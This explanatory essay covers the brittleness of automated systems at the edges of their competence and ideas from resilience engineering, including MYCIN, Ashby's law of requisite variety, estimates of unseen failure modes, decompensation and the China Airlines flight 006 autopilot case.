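# Brittleness of automation at the edges of its competence and resilience engineering

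## What brittleness and resilience mean in automated systems

Automated systems often work well under the conditions their designers planned for and fail abruptly under others. Basic cruise control, for example, opens or closes a car's throttle to hold the speed the driver has set. This works well on gentle slopes. On a steep enough descent, the controller closes the throttle completely and can do nothing more to slow the car, because the simplest versions cannot work the brakes. The car speeds up until the driver brakes, and few drivers would say afterwards that the cruise control had failed.

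Safety researchers call the range of conditions in which a system performs acceptably its *competence envelope*. A steep descent lies outside the envelope of simple cruise control. *Brittleness* is a sudden collapse of performance when events push a system outside its envelope. The cruise control is a mild case, since the error grows over seconds and the driver can feel it. *Robustness* is the ability to handle disturbances that the designers planned for, such as a headwind or a modest gradient. *Adaptive capacity* is the ability to change how one works when conditions change. The driver has some of it, because he or she can brake or pull over. Herrera (2016), in *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience*, describes it as the ability to adjust activities, resources, tactics and strategies in the face of varying demands and uncertainty, and calls it a simple extension of an old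 definition of skill. An *operator* is a person who runs, supervises or works alongside an automated system, such as the driver here, a pilot or a nurse.

Every system has an envelope, because resources are finite and the world varies. David Woods's 2016 paper *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* treats the edge of the envelope as a zone rather than a line. The zone can be crisp or blurred, fixed or moving, and it can lie somewhere other than where the people in charge think it does. Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who has studied accidents and high-risk work for some forty years, thinks such misplaced confidence is common.

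### From brittle programs to brittle systems

A brittle material snaps where a tougher one would bend. In the 1980s computer scientists applied the word to expert systems, programs meant to encode a specialist's knowledge of a narrow domain. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called these programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually gave no sign when a problem lay outside it.

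John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used as his example MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN asked about symptoms, suspected organisms and laboratory results, matched the answers against a collection of rules, and recommended antibiotics. Within its domain it scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease who worked in the same format. But if a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. The program had concepts for bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments but none for illness or death, so no rule could account for a patient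 dying before the two weeks were up.

When a user typed in a bacterium that was missing from MYCIN's vocabulary, the program returned "unrecognized response". This was inconvenient, but the user could see that something was wrong. The cholera entry, by contrast, was a legal input, and the rules turned it into an answer that looked like any other.

McCarthy's example comes from a demonstration at the keyboard, not a clinical case, since MYCIN never went into production use. He expected a physician to know that the diarrhea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well "provided the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations." The experts he consulted disagreed about whether doctors could safely use it under that condition. McCarthy suspected that some of the worry came from programmers' habit of assuming their users are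 idiots, but he had no trial to settle the question.

His definition leaves out suddenness, which is central to the entry *brittleness (expert system)* in a later textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms*. According to that entry, expert systems may fail dramatically on information even marginally outside their domain.

One response was to repair the program. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described brittleness as what happens when software meets problems its builders did not foresee, and they planned to spend a decade building a large store of everyday knowledge to overcome it. They based this approach on how people cope when their specialist knowledge runs out. People fall back, reluctantly, on more general but less powerful knowledge, and then on analogy. For example, a doctor with no idea what to do next might think of the disease as an enemy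 army and try to contain it.

In the same issue of the magazine, *Cognitive Technologies*, by Woods, then at the engineering company Westinghouse, proposed that designers treat person and machine as one "joint cognitive system" and judge it by how well the pair performed. Woods wrote that designers instead judged an expert system by whether its answers were usually correct, and in practice left the user to fetch data for the machine and catch its bad answers. He quoted an account of chip-design software that takes over the whole wiring job but leaves five wires undone. The engineer who must finish the job does not know why the program put anything where it did, and has to rethink the problem from the beginning. A pair like that may do no better than the machine alone. Woods admitted, though, that researchers knew very little about what makes people good or bad at filtering another decision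 maker's answers.

This change of unit altered what "brittle" could describe. McCarthy applied the word to the program, but Woods applies it to the whole arrangement, so MYCIN plus an alert physician might not be brittle, while a hospital or a space agency might be. The narrower use survives. *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2017) was a panel on how design affects human performance once conditions exceed a technology's competence envelope. Woods has meanwhile widened his own use further. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), a set of slides from December 2025, treats brittleness as a risk for "all agents at all scales". Woods also revives the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, whose actions fit their internal model of the world when the actual world is different. MYCIN's advice to treat cholera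 with two weeks of tetracycline is a clear example of the behavior Wiener warned about.

### What designers leave to operators

If the performance of the pair is what counts, it matters which tasks fall to the person. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge describes a designer who considers the operator unreliable and wants to replace him, but can automate only what he can specify. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that may come with little support. In many plants, normal running was automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions were manual. The operator's work is therefore concentrated at the edge of the automation's envelope and beyond it.

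The operator has to watch the automation and take over when it can't cope, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A deeper problem is that no person can check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly when it makes decisions faster and weighs more factors than a person can.

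Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. A practiced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. An unpracticed one overshoots and makes the process oscillate, then has trouble telling whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own actions. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Because a takeover usually means that something is wrong, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which later operators would not have. Her last irony is that the most successful automated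 systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is a five-page argument built on other people's studies, and some of its support is anecdotal. For example, she knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Her evidence on automation was also mixed. People controlled a single loop better by hand in one set of experiments, but in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator, performance was better with an autopilot. Bainbridge took this to suggest that automated help is best used when the workload is high. She also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time but are less effective when they don't.

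### How resilience engineering began

Resilience engineering is the branch of safety research that studies how complex systems, and the people in them, cope with surprise. It grew out of failures at NASA. An investigation in 2000 examined a series of failed Mars missions, and another followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. In *How to Design a Safety Organization*, a chapter in the field's founding book, Woods pointed out that the two inquiries had reached much the same diagnosis. Pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper", together with poor feedback about shrinking safety margins, had led managers to accept riskier and riskier decisions without intending to. Woods had advised the Columbia investigation, and his first work on resilience engineering dates to 2000–2003, according to his Ohio State University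 biography, *Woods, David*. He counts Columbia as a brittle failure because people discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its boundaries.

Fourteen researchers held the first symposium on resilience engineering in Söderköping, Sweden, on October 25–29, 2004, and the book *Resilience Engineering* followed in 2006. By the fourth symposium, the field had settled on a definition. Hollnagel and Rigaud (2011), in *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium*, call a system resilient if it can change how it works ahead of a disruption, in the middle of one or afterwards, and so keep doing its essential work whether or not anyone saw the disruption coming. This definition includes much of ordinary competent management, whereas Woods uses the word mainly for how systems handle surprise.

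Erik Hollnagel, who edited the 2006 book with Woods and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, divides resilient performance into four potentials:

- To *respond* is to know what to do when something changes, and to have the means to do it.
- To *monitor* is to watch for whatever could soon affect performance, inside the system or outside it.
- To *learn* is to draw the right lessons from experience, including the days when nothing went wrong.
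- To *anticipate* is to look further ahead, at changes that may threaten the system's ability to function, and in the formulation of Linköping University (2007) it includes a willingness to prepare even when the outcome is uncertain.

All four are things a system does. Woods (2018) makes the same point in the title of *Resilience is a Verb*, and credits Hollnagel with repeating it since the field began. Cruise control monitors one quantity and responds in one way, and it neither learns nor anticipates. Anesthesiologists do much better. In *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview with the software magazine Increment, Woods described how they notice early signs that a crunch has become more likely, even if it is still improbable, and act to free resources before it comes.

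### Four senses of "resilience"

By the 2010s, the word "resilience" had become so popular that researchers were using it to mean quite different things. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (Woods, 2015) sorted these uses into four groups, and a hospital emergency department can illustrate each.

*Rebound* is recovery from a trauma and a return to equilibrium, as when a hospital department gets back to normal after a terrible night. *Robustness*, which many writers treat as a synonym for resilience, is the ability to handle anticipated disturbances, as when a backup generator starts during a power failure. *Graceful extensibility* is the ability to extend adaptive capacity when surprise challenges a system's limits. In a mass-casualty event, for example, the department improvises by taking over extra space, calling in staff from the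 rest of the hospital and changing its priorities so that it can keep treating patients. Woods coined the term as the opposite of brittleness and later built a theory on it. *Sustained adaptability* is the ability to keep adapting to new surprises over a longer period as conditions evolve. Woods connects it with the way networks of interdependent units fit together.

The distinction between robustness and graceful extensibility matters most for automation, because engineers can improve the first without improving the second. For example, a cruise control that can also apply the brakes will manage steep hills, so its envelope is larger, but ice is still outside it. Woods told Increment that NASA's Mission Control used to rehearse anomalies all the time so that controllers could practice teamwork for an event no one had anticipated, not to prepare for the specific failure in the exercise. He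 also distinguished reliability from both robustness and graceful extensibility. Reliability is a record of past performance, and it predicts the future only as far as the future resembles the past.

### Two claims to test

Much of this literature rests on the claims that automation fails abruptly at its limits and that people supply the capacity it lacks. Woods asserted versions of both in 2016, writing that systems in general are more brittle than their stakeholders realize, and that responsible people throughout an organization compensate by anticipating bottlenecks and filling gaps.

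He acknowledged that the evidence for this is mostly case studies. Case studies can show in detail how a collapse unfolded or how a team averted one, but they are much weaker evidence of how often either happens. Investigators study collapses, so a machine whose performance declined slowly and harmlessly is unlikely to attract a study, and enough machines like that would count against the claim about abrupt failure. Testing the claim about people requires comparing what the operator did with what the automation would have done alone, which accident reports rarely do. The comparison must also include operators who noticed nothing or who stepped in and made matters worse.

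The claims are also hard to test separately. When operators fill the gaps well, the record shows the machine working, and anyone who reads it will overestimate the machine's competence envelope. Woods thinks managers under pressure to produce may then cut the resources operators were using to fill the gaps.

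## Why designers cannot foresee every operating condition

The most direct way to prevent brittle failures would be to give a machine a response to every condition it could meet. The designer would need to know all the conditions, and the machine would need enough different responses. In the 1950s, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby showed mathematically how many responses are enough.

### Ashby's table game

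Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in animals and machines, treats control as a game between two players. D supplies disturbances, and R, the regulator, acts to keep some important quantity within limits. An automatic pilot, for example, has to keep an airplane's yaw, pitch and roll within limits despite disturbances such as gusts of wind, passengers moving about and uneven engine thrust.

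Both players can see a table like the one below. D chooses a row, and then R, knowing D's choice, chooses a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win here by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. But if R can no longer use column γ, D can play 3 and R can get only *c* or *b*. Basic cruise control on a steep descent is in this position, because the car will speed at every throttle setting.

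Ashby then ruled out tables that make regulation too easy. In the tables he kept, no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator R always made the same move, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome.

Under that assumption, suppose D has 12 possible moves and R has four, and R tries to produce the same outcome every time. Each column contains a given outcome at most once, so R's four columns can produce it against at most four of D's moves. Covering all 12 moves therefore takes at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 different outcomes, and some tables may require more.

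Engineers often measure such quantities in bits, where *n* equally likely possibilities amount to log2(*n*) bits. Division then becomes subtraction:

log2(12) − log2(4) = log2(3), or about 3.58 − 2 = 1.58 bits.

Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, written H, which is the average uncertainty about something in bits. Let O be the outcome, and let H(R|D) be the uncertainty about the response that remains once one knows the disturbance. The joint uncertainty about disturbance and response comes to the same total in whichever order one adds it up:

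H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

The rule against repeats becomes the assumption that, for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R). Knowing the response cannot make the outcome more uncertain on average, so H(O) ≥ H(O|R). Putting these together gives

H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The middle term is zero if the regulator always answers a given disturbance in the same way. It is positive if the responses are partly random, which raises the minimum. Dropping it leaves the general form:

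H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

According to the law of *requisite variety*, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Ashby summarized this as "variety can destroy variety". *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) connects the law with a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

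The law is a fact about arrangements in a table, so no experiment or invention can overturn it. For the same reason, people sometimes infer too much from it about real machines. Three outcomes are no problem if all three are acceptable, as when a cruise control lets the speed drift by a mile an hour. Repeats, where one response gives the same outcome for different disturbances, are also common in practice. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler has whisky, gin and sherry. He can serve whoever comes, because gin suits Mrs. B and sherry suits either of the men.

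Ashby extended the law of requisite variety to cases where several disturbances lead to the same outcome under a given response. If the disturbances are the rows of a table, the responses are its columns, and each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes is the number of disturbances divided by *k* times the number of responses. With 12 disturbances, four responses and *k* = 3, the minimum is one, which is perfect control. A machine with few responses can therefore handle many disturbances if most of them make no difference. To find out whether this is true of a particular machine, the designer has to fill in the table, which requires knowing the disturbances in advance.

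### Conditions that nobody listed

Suppose thirty yes-or-no factors matter to an automated car, such as whether it is dark, the road is wet, a sensor is dirty, or a police officer is directing traffic. They combine in 2^30 ways, or 1,073,741,824. A simulator that tested one combination per second would take 34 years to test them all. With ten more factors, it would take about 35,000 years.

Thirty factors with two settings each can be combined in about a billion ways, and no engineer tests them all. If failures come from pairs of factors, there is much less to check. Thirty factors form 435 pairs, each with four combinations of settings, for a total of 1,740. Every test run covers 435 of these. For sets of four factors the total is 438,480, still far short of a billion. Selective testing can therefore work well when failures involve only a few factors at a time.

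*Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, a paper on probabilistic risk assessment, has a category for seemingly unrelated events, practices and influences that combine, usually over time, and suddenly create a startling state. Its example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Testing combinations of listed factors also cannot reveal a factor missing from the list. MYCIN's designers could have tried every combination of its inputs without discovering that a patient might die during treatment, because the program did not represent death. Even a complete list may not stay complete. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe*, a blog post about Woods's ideas, argues that engineers who promise to build a system right next time forget that they will again be short of time and staff, and that the system will again change in ways they did not predict.

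Statisticians can still estimate how much is missing from a list without knowing what is missing. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking center. *NOVA* (2026) gives the Good–Turing estimate as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size.

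Suppose a fleet of automated cars has logged a million trips, and its engineers have assigned each trip to one kind of operating condition. If 500 of those kinds came up exactly once, the chance that the next trip brings a new kind is about 500 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 2,000. This is because 500 of the million trips match no other trip in the log, so each of them would have looked new if it had come last. At that rate, a fleet making 100,000 trips a day would meet new conditions on about fifty trips the next day.

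The standard error bounds in *NOVA* shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size. For a million trips, the bound is about 1 in 1,000, which is twice the estimate itself. The actual error will often be much smaller, but these bounds do not guarantee it.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a bound on the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. The bound adapts to the data and helps developers decide when to stop testing an AI system, and it remains valid however often they check it. The researchers tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, AI programs that write and change software. At most 1,033 of the sessions contained failures, yet automated sorting produced 538 kinds of failure, more than one for every two failed sessions. Even with perfect labels,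 the procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below one in ten. A variant that relied mostly on a cheaper, imperfect labeler needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions.

These methods estimate the chance of meeting a new condition, but not what that condition will be or how much harm it will do. The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides conditions into kinds. If every trip counts as its own kind, the estimate is always 100 percent. Seeing a condition once may not help much, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to conditions that a machine-learning system has met fewer than a required number of times.

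A more serious limitation is that future conditions have to resemble past ones. The guarantee from Li and colleagues holds if tasks in use come from the same distribution as tasks in testing, or from one that differs in a known way. A fleet's million trips in a desert city support no such guarantee for its first winter in the north. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change *distribution shift*.

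### Restricting the environment

Designers usually respond by simplifying the conditions the system must handle. Trains run on rails, so they don't need to be steered. A factory can put a robot inside a fenced cell and cut the power whenever someone opens the gate. Developers of automated vehicles define an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions the system is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The system is supposed to drive only within that domain.

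Restricting the operating environment can greatly simplify the problem. If the developers fix ten of the thirty factors in the earlier example, about a million combinations remain instead of a billion. In terms of Ashby's law, the restriction lowers H(disturbances), so the same responses can handle a larger share of the disturbances that remain.

Ashby described a related strategy, the passive block. A tortoise's shell reduces various blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside, and he put tree bark, a seal's blubber and the human skull in the same class. He put a fencer without armor, who has to watch his opponent closely and parry each attack, at the other extreme. In the table, a shell makes many rows lead to the same outcome, which is a large *k*, without the tortoise having to recognize what is attacking it.

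Some restrictions work better than others partly because they don't require the designer to foresee every case. A fence around a robot keeps out technicians, lost visitors and dogs, even if the designer never considered dogs. Part of an operational design domain can work like a fence, for example when a company keeps its vehicles on a closed site. But much of the domain describes conditions that somebody has to check. A car designed only for dry weather, for example, leaves its domain if rain starts during a trip.

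A domain defined in this way protects people only if the vehicle, or someone watching it, notices the change and can respond safely. A slow campus shuttle can usually stop safely, but a car in a highway tunnel may not be able to. The designer's foresight still matters inside the domain. A rule against driving in snow exists because someone thought of snow, and a domain limited to dry streets in daylight still includes all the unusual events that happen there.

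So restricting the operating conditions works best where a physical barrier keeps other conditions out, or where the boundary is easy to detect and stopping is safe. Restriction also limits how a system can respond to problems. For example, rails remove the need to steer a train, but they also prevent it from going around a fallen tree.

### Robust yet fragile

John Doyle, a control theorist at the California Institute of Technology, has a general argument about such trade-offs, known as "robust yet fragile". *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise* (Alderson, 2019), a set of slides by one of Doyle's longtime collaborators, defines robustness only for a particular property of a system and a particular set of disturbances. The same system can be fragile in another property or to another disturbance.

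Protecting a system against most disturbances may make it extremely fragile to others, usually because something hijacks the protective mechanism. The Internet, for example, forwards packets of data as best it can. This helps ordinary messages get through, but it also delivers the flood of packets that an attacker sends to knock out a website. Similarly, the body's ability to regenerate goes with a vulnerability to cancer.

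Protection also adds parts. Alderson points out that much of a complex system's machinery serves robustness and contributes nothing to its basic function. A car can move without anti-skid brakes, traction control or airbags. But each of these can fail or act at the wrong moment, and every new part that can be either working or broken doubles the number of combinations in the designer's table. If the designer responds to these new weaknesses with more protection, the system enters what Alderson calls a complexity–robustness spiral.

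Alderson presents the idea that nobody can escape this tradeoff as a conjecture. In control theory there is an actual theorem of this kind, which he lists among his examples of hard limits. Let S(ω) be the factor by which a feedback controller multiplies the effect of a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. The controller dampens the disturbance where S is below 1 and amplifies it where S is above 1. For a broad class of linear systems that are stable without the controller, the Bode integral is

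∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller helps, so it must be positive at others. A cruise control of this type that smooths out long hills must make the car respond more strongly to some quicker disturbance. But the theorem does not fix how much harm this does. A designer can sometimes spread the amplification over a wide range of frequencies, where hardly anyone will notice it.

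Nothing so exact exists for a hospital or an airline. The argument there rests on examples, which are easy to find because almost any safeguard has some drawback. The examples also don't show whether the new weakness is worse than the old one. A seat belt can trap someone in a sinking car, but seat belts save far more people than they trap. Doyle's argument is a good reason to look for the weakness a safeguard introduces, but not to leave the safeguard out.

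### Situational and fundamental surprise

Designers will always miss some conditions, so it would be useful to know what kind of surprise to expect. Zvi Lanir, an Israeli scholar of intelligence failures, distinguished two kinds in his work on the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. A *situational surprise* is an unexpected event that fits people's existing picture of how the world works. A *fundamental surprise* shows that this picture is wrong and forces them to revise it. According to Shapira's *Early Warning Revisited*, Lanir argued that the war was a fundamental surprise for Israel, and that the failure went beyond misjudging when or where an attack would come.

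Lanir illustrated the difference with a story about the lexicographer Noah Webster, which Woods, Dekker and colleagues discuss in *Behind Human Error*. Webster comes home unexpectedly and finds his wife in the arms of a servant. "You surprised me," she says. "And you have astonished me," he replies. Mrs. Webster knew that her husband might find out and was wrong only about when he would be home, whereas he was wrong about his marriage. Knowing that he would return early would have spared her the surprise, but no advance information could have spared him, because learning of the affair would itself have been the shock.

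The story is almost certainly invented. In *Anecdote*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, O'Toole (2013) reported that the earliest version he could find was from 1896, more than fifty years after Webster's death. The joke also circulates with the roles reversed, so that Webster has something to hide and tells the lady that he is surprised and she is astonished.

Alderson uses a lottery to make the same distinction. Winning after buying a ticket is a situational surprise, while winning without buying one is a fundamental surprise, and the winner will have to rethink how lotteries work.

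Robert Wears, an emergency physician at the University of Florida, brought the idea to health-care technology. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) examines a computer failure at a large teaching hospital. A piece of network hardware broke, and nearly all the hospital's computer systems went down. Technicians replaced the part, but the system would not restart. Software left over from a "high availability computing" project, which the hospital had abandoned some years earlier, was interfering with the restart, and a second, unrelated piece of hardware had also failed. After replacing that hardware, the technicians found that the old project had changed the permissions on the start-up files, so nobody in the department could correct them.

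The outage lasted 67 hours. The hospital canceled 52 major procedures, sent at least 70 ambulance cases elsewhere and incurred close to $4 million in direct costs. As far as anyone knows, no patient came to harm. Staff adapted the command system they used for hurricanes, and finance employees, who could not send bills, carried orders and test results around the building.

At first the failure looked like a situational surprise, since hardware breaks and the hospital had lost all its computers once, thirteen years earlier. The discovery about the permissions was different because the technical staff had assumed that they understood their own systems and could maintain them, and that only sabotage could compromise the most privileged level of access. They now had to wonder what else a long series of vendors and consultants had left behind. The case also fits Doyle's argument well, because a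 project meant to keep the computers running contributed to their failure to start.

People learned different lessons depending on which story they had heard. The hospital's review produced 104 specific lessons, mostly local and technical. The information technology department went further. It reviewed earlier changes to its systems, stopped allowing vendors to make undocumented ones, and resolved to act on the assumption that there would be more surprises. Very little of this spread to the rest of the hospital. Wears and Webb thought people had accepted the story of a broken part because it came first and was easier to understand. They also thought the plan to replace the whole records system made the old one seem less worth investigating.

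### Whether the distinction holds up in advance

A fixed list of hazards leaves room for two different kinds of surprise. A listed hazard may turn out to be more likely than people thought, in which case they can raise its probability. A hazard may also be missing from the list, so that it has no probability to raise and someone has to add it.

Whether a failure counts as situational or fundamental depends on how specific the list is. The hospital knew that it could lose all its computers, but not that it could lose them for days because a forgotten project had changed some permissions. An entry as vague as "something breaks" would make almost every failure situational, while a sufficiently detailed list would make almost every failure fundamental. The Good–Turing estimate has the same difficulty, because finer categories produce more kinds seen only once. Combinations of familiar events,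 as at Three Mile Island, are particularly hard to classify because the list may include each event but not the combination.

The answer also depends on whose beliefs one considers. The Websters were surprised by the same event in different ways. At the hospital, nurses needed to be ready for a computer failure but had no reason to have beliefs about start-up permissions. The aviation industry already knew that ice could block speed sensors when this happened to Air France flight 447 in 2009, but it still surprised the crew. In practice, then, the difference seems to be one of degree, because some surprises force people to give up more of their beliefs than others. One can draw a sharp line only after specifying the beliefs and who holds them.

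Experts can disagree about the classification even with decades of hindsight. In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, Bar (2025), a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, disagrees with Lanir and calls the 1973 war a situational surprise, because the Egyptian and Syrian armies were Israeli intelligence's main focus. The two could agree on all the facts and still classify the war differently, because Bar asks whether the threat was on the agenda, whereas Lanir was concerned with what Israelis believed about themselves and their situation.

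Resilience researchers warn that people tend to explain fundamental surprises away as local faults. Woods and colleagues describe an organization where people noticed a fire at an overseas site but thought it irrelevant until they had one of their own. The warning is sensible, but it can make the theory hard to refute, because anyone who calls an event situational may appear to be in denial. Wears and Webb avoid this problem by treating both readings of the outage as valid. In a fairer test, an organization would write down its assumptions beforehand, and outsiders would judge later events against them.

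Nobody can use the distinction to list fundamental surprises in advance, since listing one would make it an anticipated hazard. It can still be useful during an event. The hospital fully understood its problem about 36 hours into the outage, with more than a day still to go. Bar also suggests an observable difference in recovery time. Recovery from a situational surprise tends to be quick because the necessary knowledge and tools already exist, while recovery from a fundamental one takes much longer because people have to build them.

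When an automated system meets a situation its model doesn't cover, the outcome depends heavily on who is available to revise the model. Alderson considers a computer model that guides decisions, the person who built it and the person who uses it. If both people are present when a fundamental surprise occurs, they can repair the model together. If the builder has moved on, the user can abandon the model and improvise. If software has replaced the user, the builder may be too slow to step in. If the builder has left and software has replaced the user, nobody remains who could notice that the model no longer fits.

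## How automation can hide growing trouble until it fails

People can correct a mistaken understanding of a situation only after they notice that something is wrong, and automation can delay that moment. Suppose a car on cruise control starts up a hill that gradually steepens. The controller keeps opening the throttle to hold the speed steady. A driver who watches only the speed sees no sign of trouble until the throttle is fully open, when the engine has no more power to add and the car begins to slow.

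Researchers call this pattern *decompensation*. A system offsets a growing disturbance until it exhausts its capacity to respond, and then its performance collapses. The term comes from medicine. A weakened heart may pump enough blood for years because the body retains fluid and makes the heart beat faster and harder. The patient may feel fairly well meanwhile. When these responses are no longer enough, fluid backs up into the lungs, and the patient may struggle to breathe within hours.

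Something similar can happen to an injured child who is bleeding. The blood vessels tighten and the heart speeds up, so blood pressure can stay near normal until the child has lost a large share of their blood, and then it drops quickly. A doctor who measures only blood pressure may find nothing wrong. The pulse is more informative because it shows how hard the body is working to keep the pressure up.

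### A worked example

Let *x* be the error, meaning how far some quantity has drifted from its target. A disturbance *d* pushes the error up and the controller's corrective output *u* pushes it down, so the error changes at the rate

dx/dt = d − u

Suppose the disturbance grows steadily, with d = 0.1t and *t* in minutes, and the controller matches it exactly up to a limit of 1. For the first 10 minutes *u* equals *d*, and the error stays at zero. After that the controller is stuck at 1, the disturbance exceeds it by 0.1(t − 10), and adding up the excess over time gives

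x = 0.05(t − 10)²

| Minute | Disturbance | Share of limit in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 40% | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 80% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 100% | 0 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 100% | 0.2 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 100% | 1.25 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 100% | 5 |

A display of error shows nothing until after minute 10 and reads 0.2 at minute 12. A display of effort shows 80 percent of the limit in use at minute 8, two minutes before the limit is reached. The disturbance grows at the same rate throughout. If it had stopped growing at minute 9, the error record would have been the same as on a day with no disturbance.

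Real controllers are less perfect than this one. Many simple ones respond in proportion to the error, so that u = kx, and need some error to act. Such a controller reaches its limit of 1 when the error is 1/k. That error is 0.2 when *k* = 5, which an attentive operator might notice, but only 0.02 when *k* = 50. Tighter control therefore makes it harder for the operator to notice that the controller has reached its limit.

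The example also shows why switching the automation off can be dangerous, even when the operator does it early. If the operator disconnects the controller at minute 8 and puts nothing in its place, the full disturbance of 0.8 acts at once, and the error reaches 0.2 in about 15 seconds instead of the four minutes it would have taken if the operator had done nothing. To take over smoothly, a person has to know how large the controller's correction was and supply the same correction.

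### When help takes time to arrive

Woods and Branlat describe three basic patterns of failure in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (2011): decompensation, groups working at cross-purposes, and people getting stuck in outdated behavior. They say a system decompensates when it exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. Their examples come from urban firefighting and crisis management.

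This is broader than the worked example because the trouble doesn't have to be hidden. An officer at a fire can see the flames spreading and may still run out of crews. Woods later described this problem of tempo as the risk that responses will be too slow and stale to keep pace with events, and said that skill at anticipation offsets it.

The numbers above show how early an operator may need to call for help. Suppose help takes five minutes to arrive. If the operator calls at minute 12, when the display shows an error of 0.2, help arrives at minute 17, when the error is 2.45. Even if the operator calls at minute 8, help arrives at minute 13, three minutes after the controller has reached its limit. To have help in place by minute 10, the operator must call at minute 5, when half the controller's capacity is unused and the display shows no error. A manager who looks only at results may well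 think that call a waste.

American fire departments partly address the problem of hidden trouble by using the phrase "all hands" for a fire at which every unit sent is already working. The fire may be under control, but the officer in charge has nobody left to send in if it spreads.

### China Airlines flight 006

On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the events from the flight recorder. According to its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the engine failed to speed up with the other three at about 10:11 and flamed out at about 10:12:42.

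With less thrust on the right, the airplane tended to swing and roll to the right. A pilot would normally counter this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot could not move it. The autopilot could only roll the airplane to the left with the ailerons and spoilers, which are movable panels on the wings. It could move them only as far as a pilot would by turning the control wheel about 22 degrees. As the autopilot applied more correction, the captain's control wheel turned farther to the left.

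| Time | Control wheel | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | about 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

The middle column shows the effort and the right-hand column shows the error. The wheel movement nearly tripled in 40 seconds while the bank angle hardly changed. After the autopilot reached its limit, the airplane rolled slowly at first and then faster and faster.

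In one respect this was worse than the worked example, where the disturbance grows on its own, because here the correction added to the trouble. Holding the wings up without the rudder made the airplane slip sideways, which added drag. The airplane therefore lost speed faster, and the lower speed made it harder to control.

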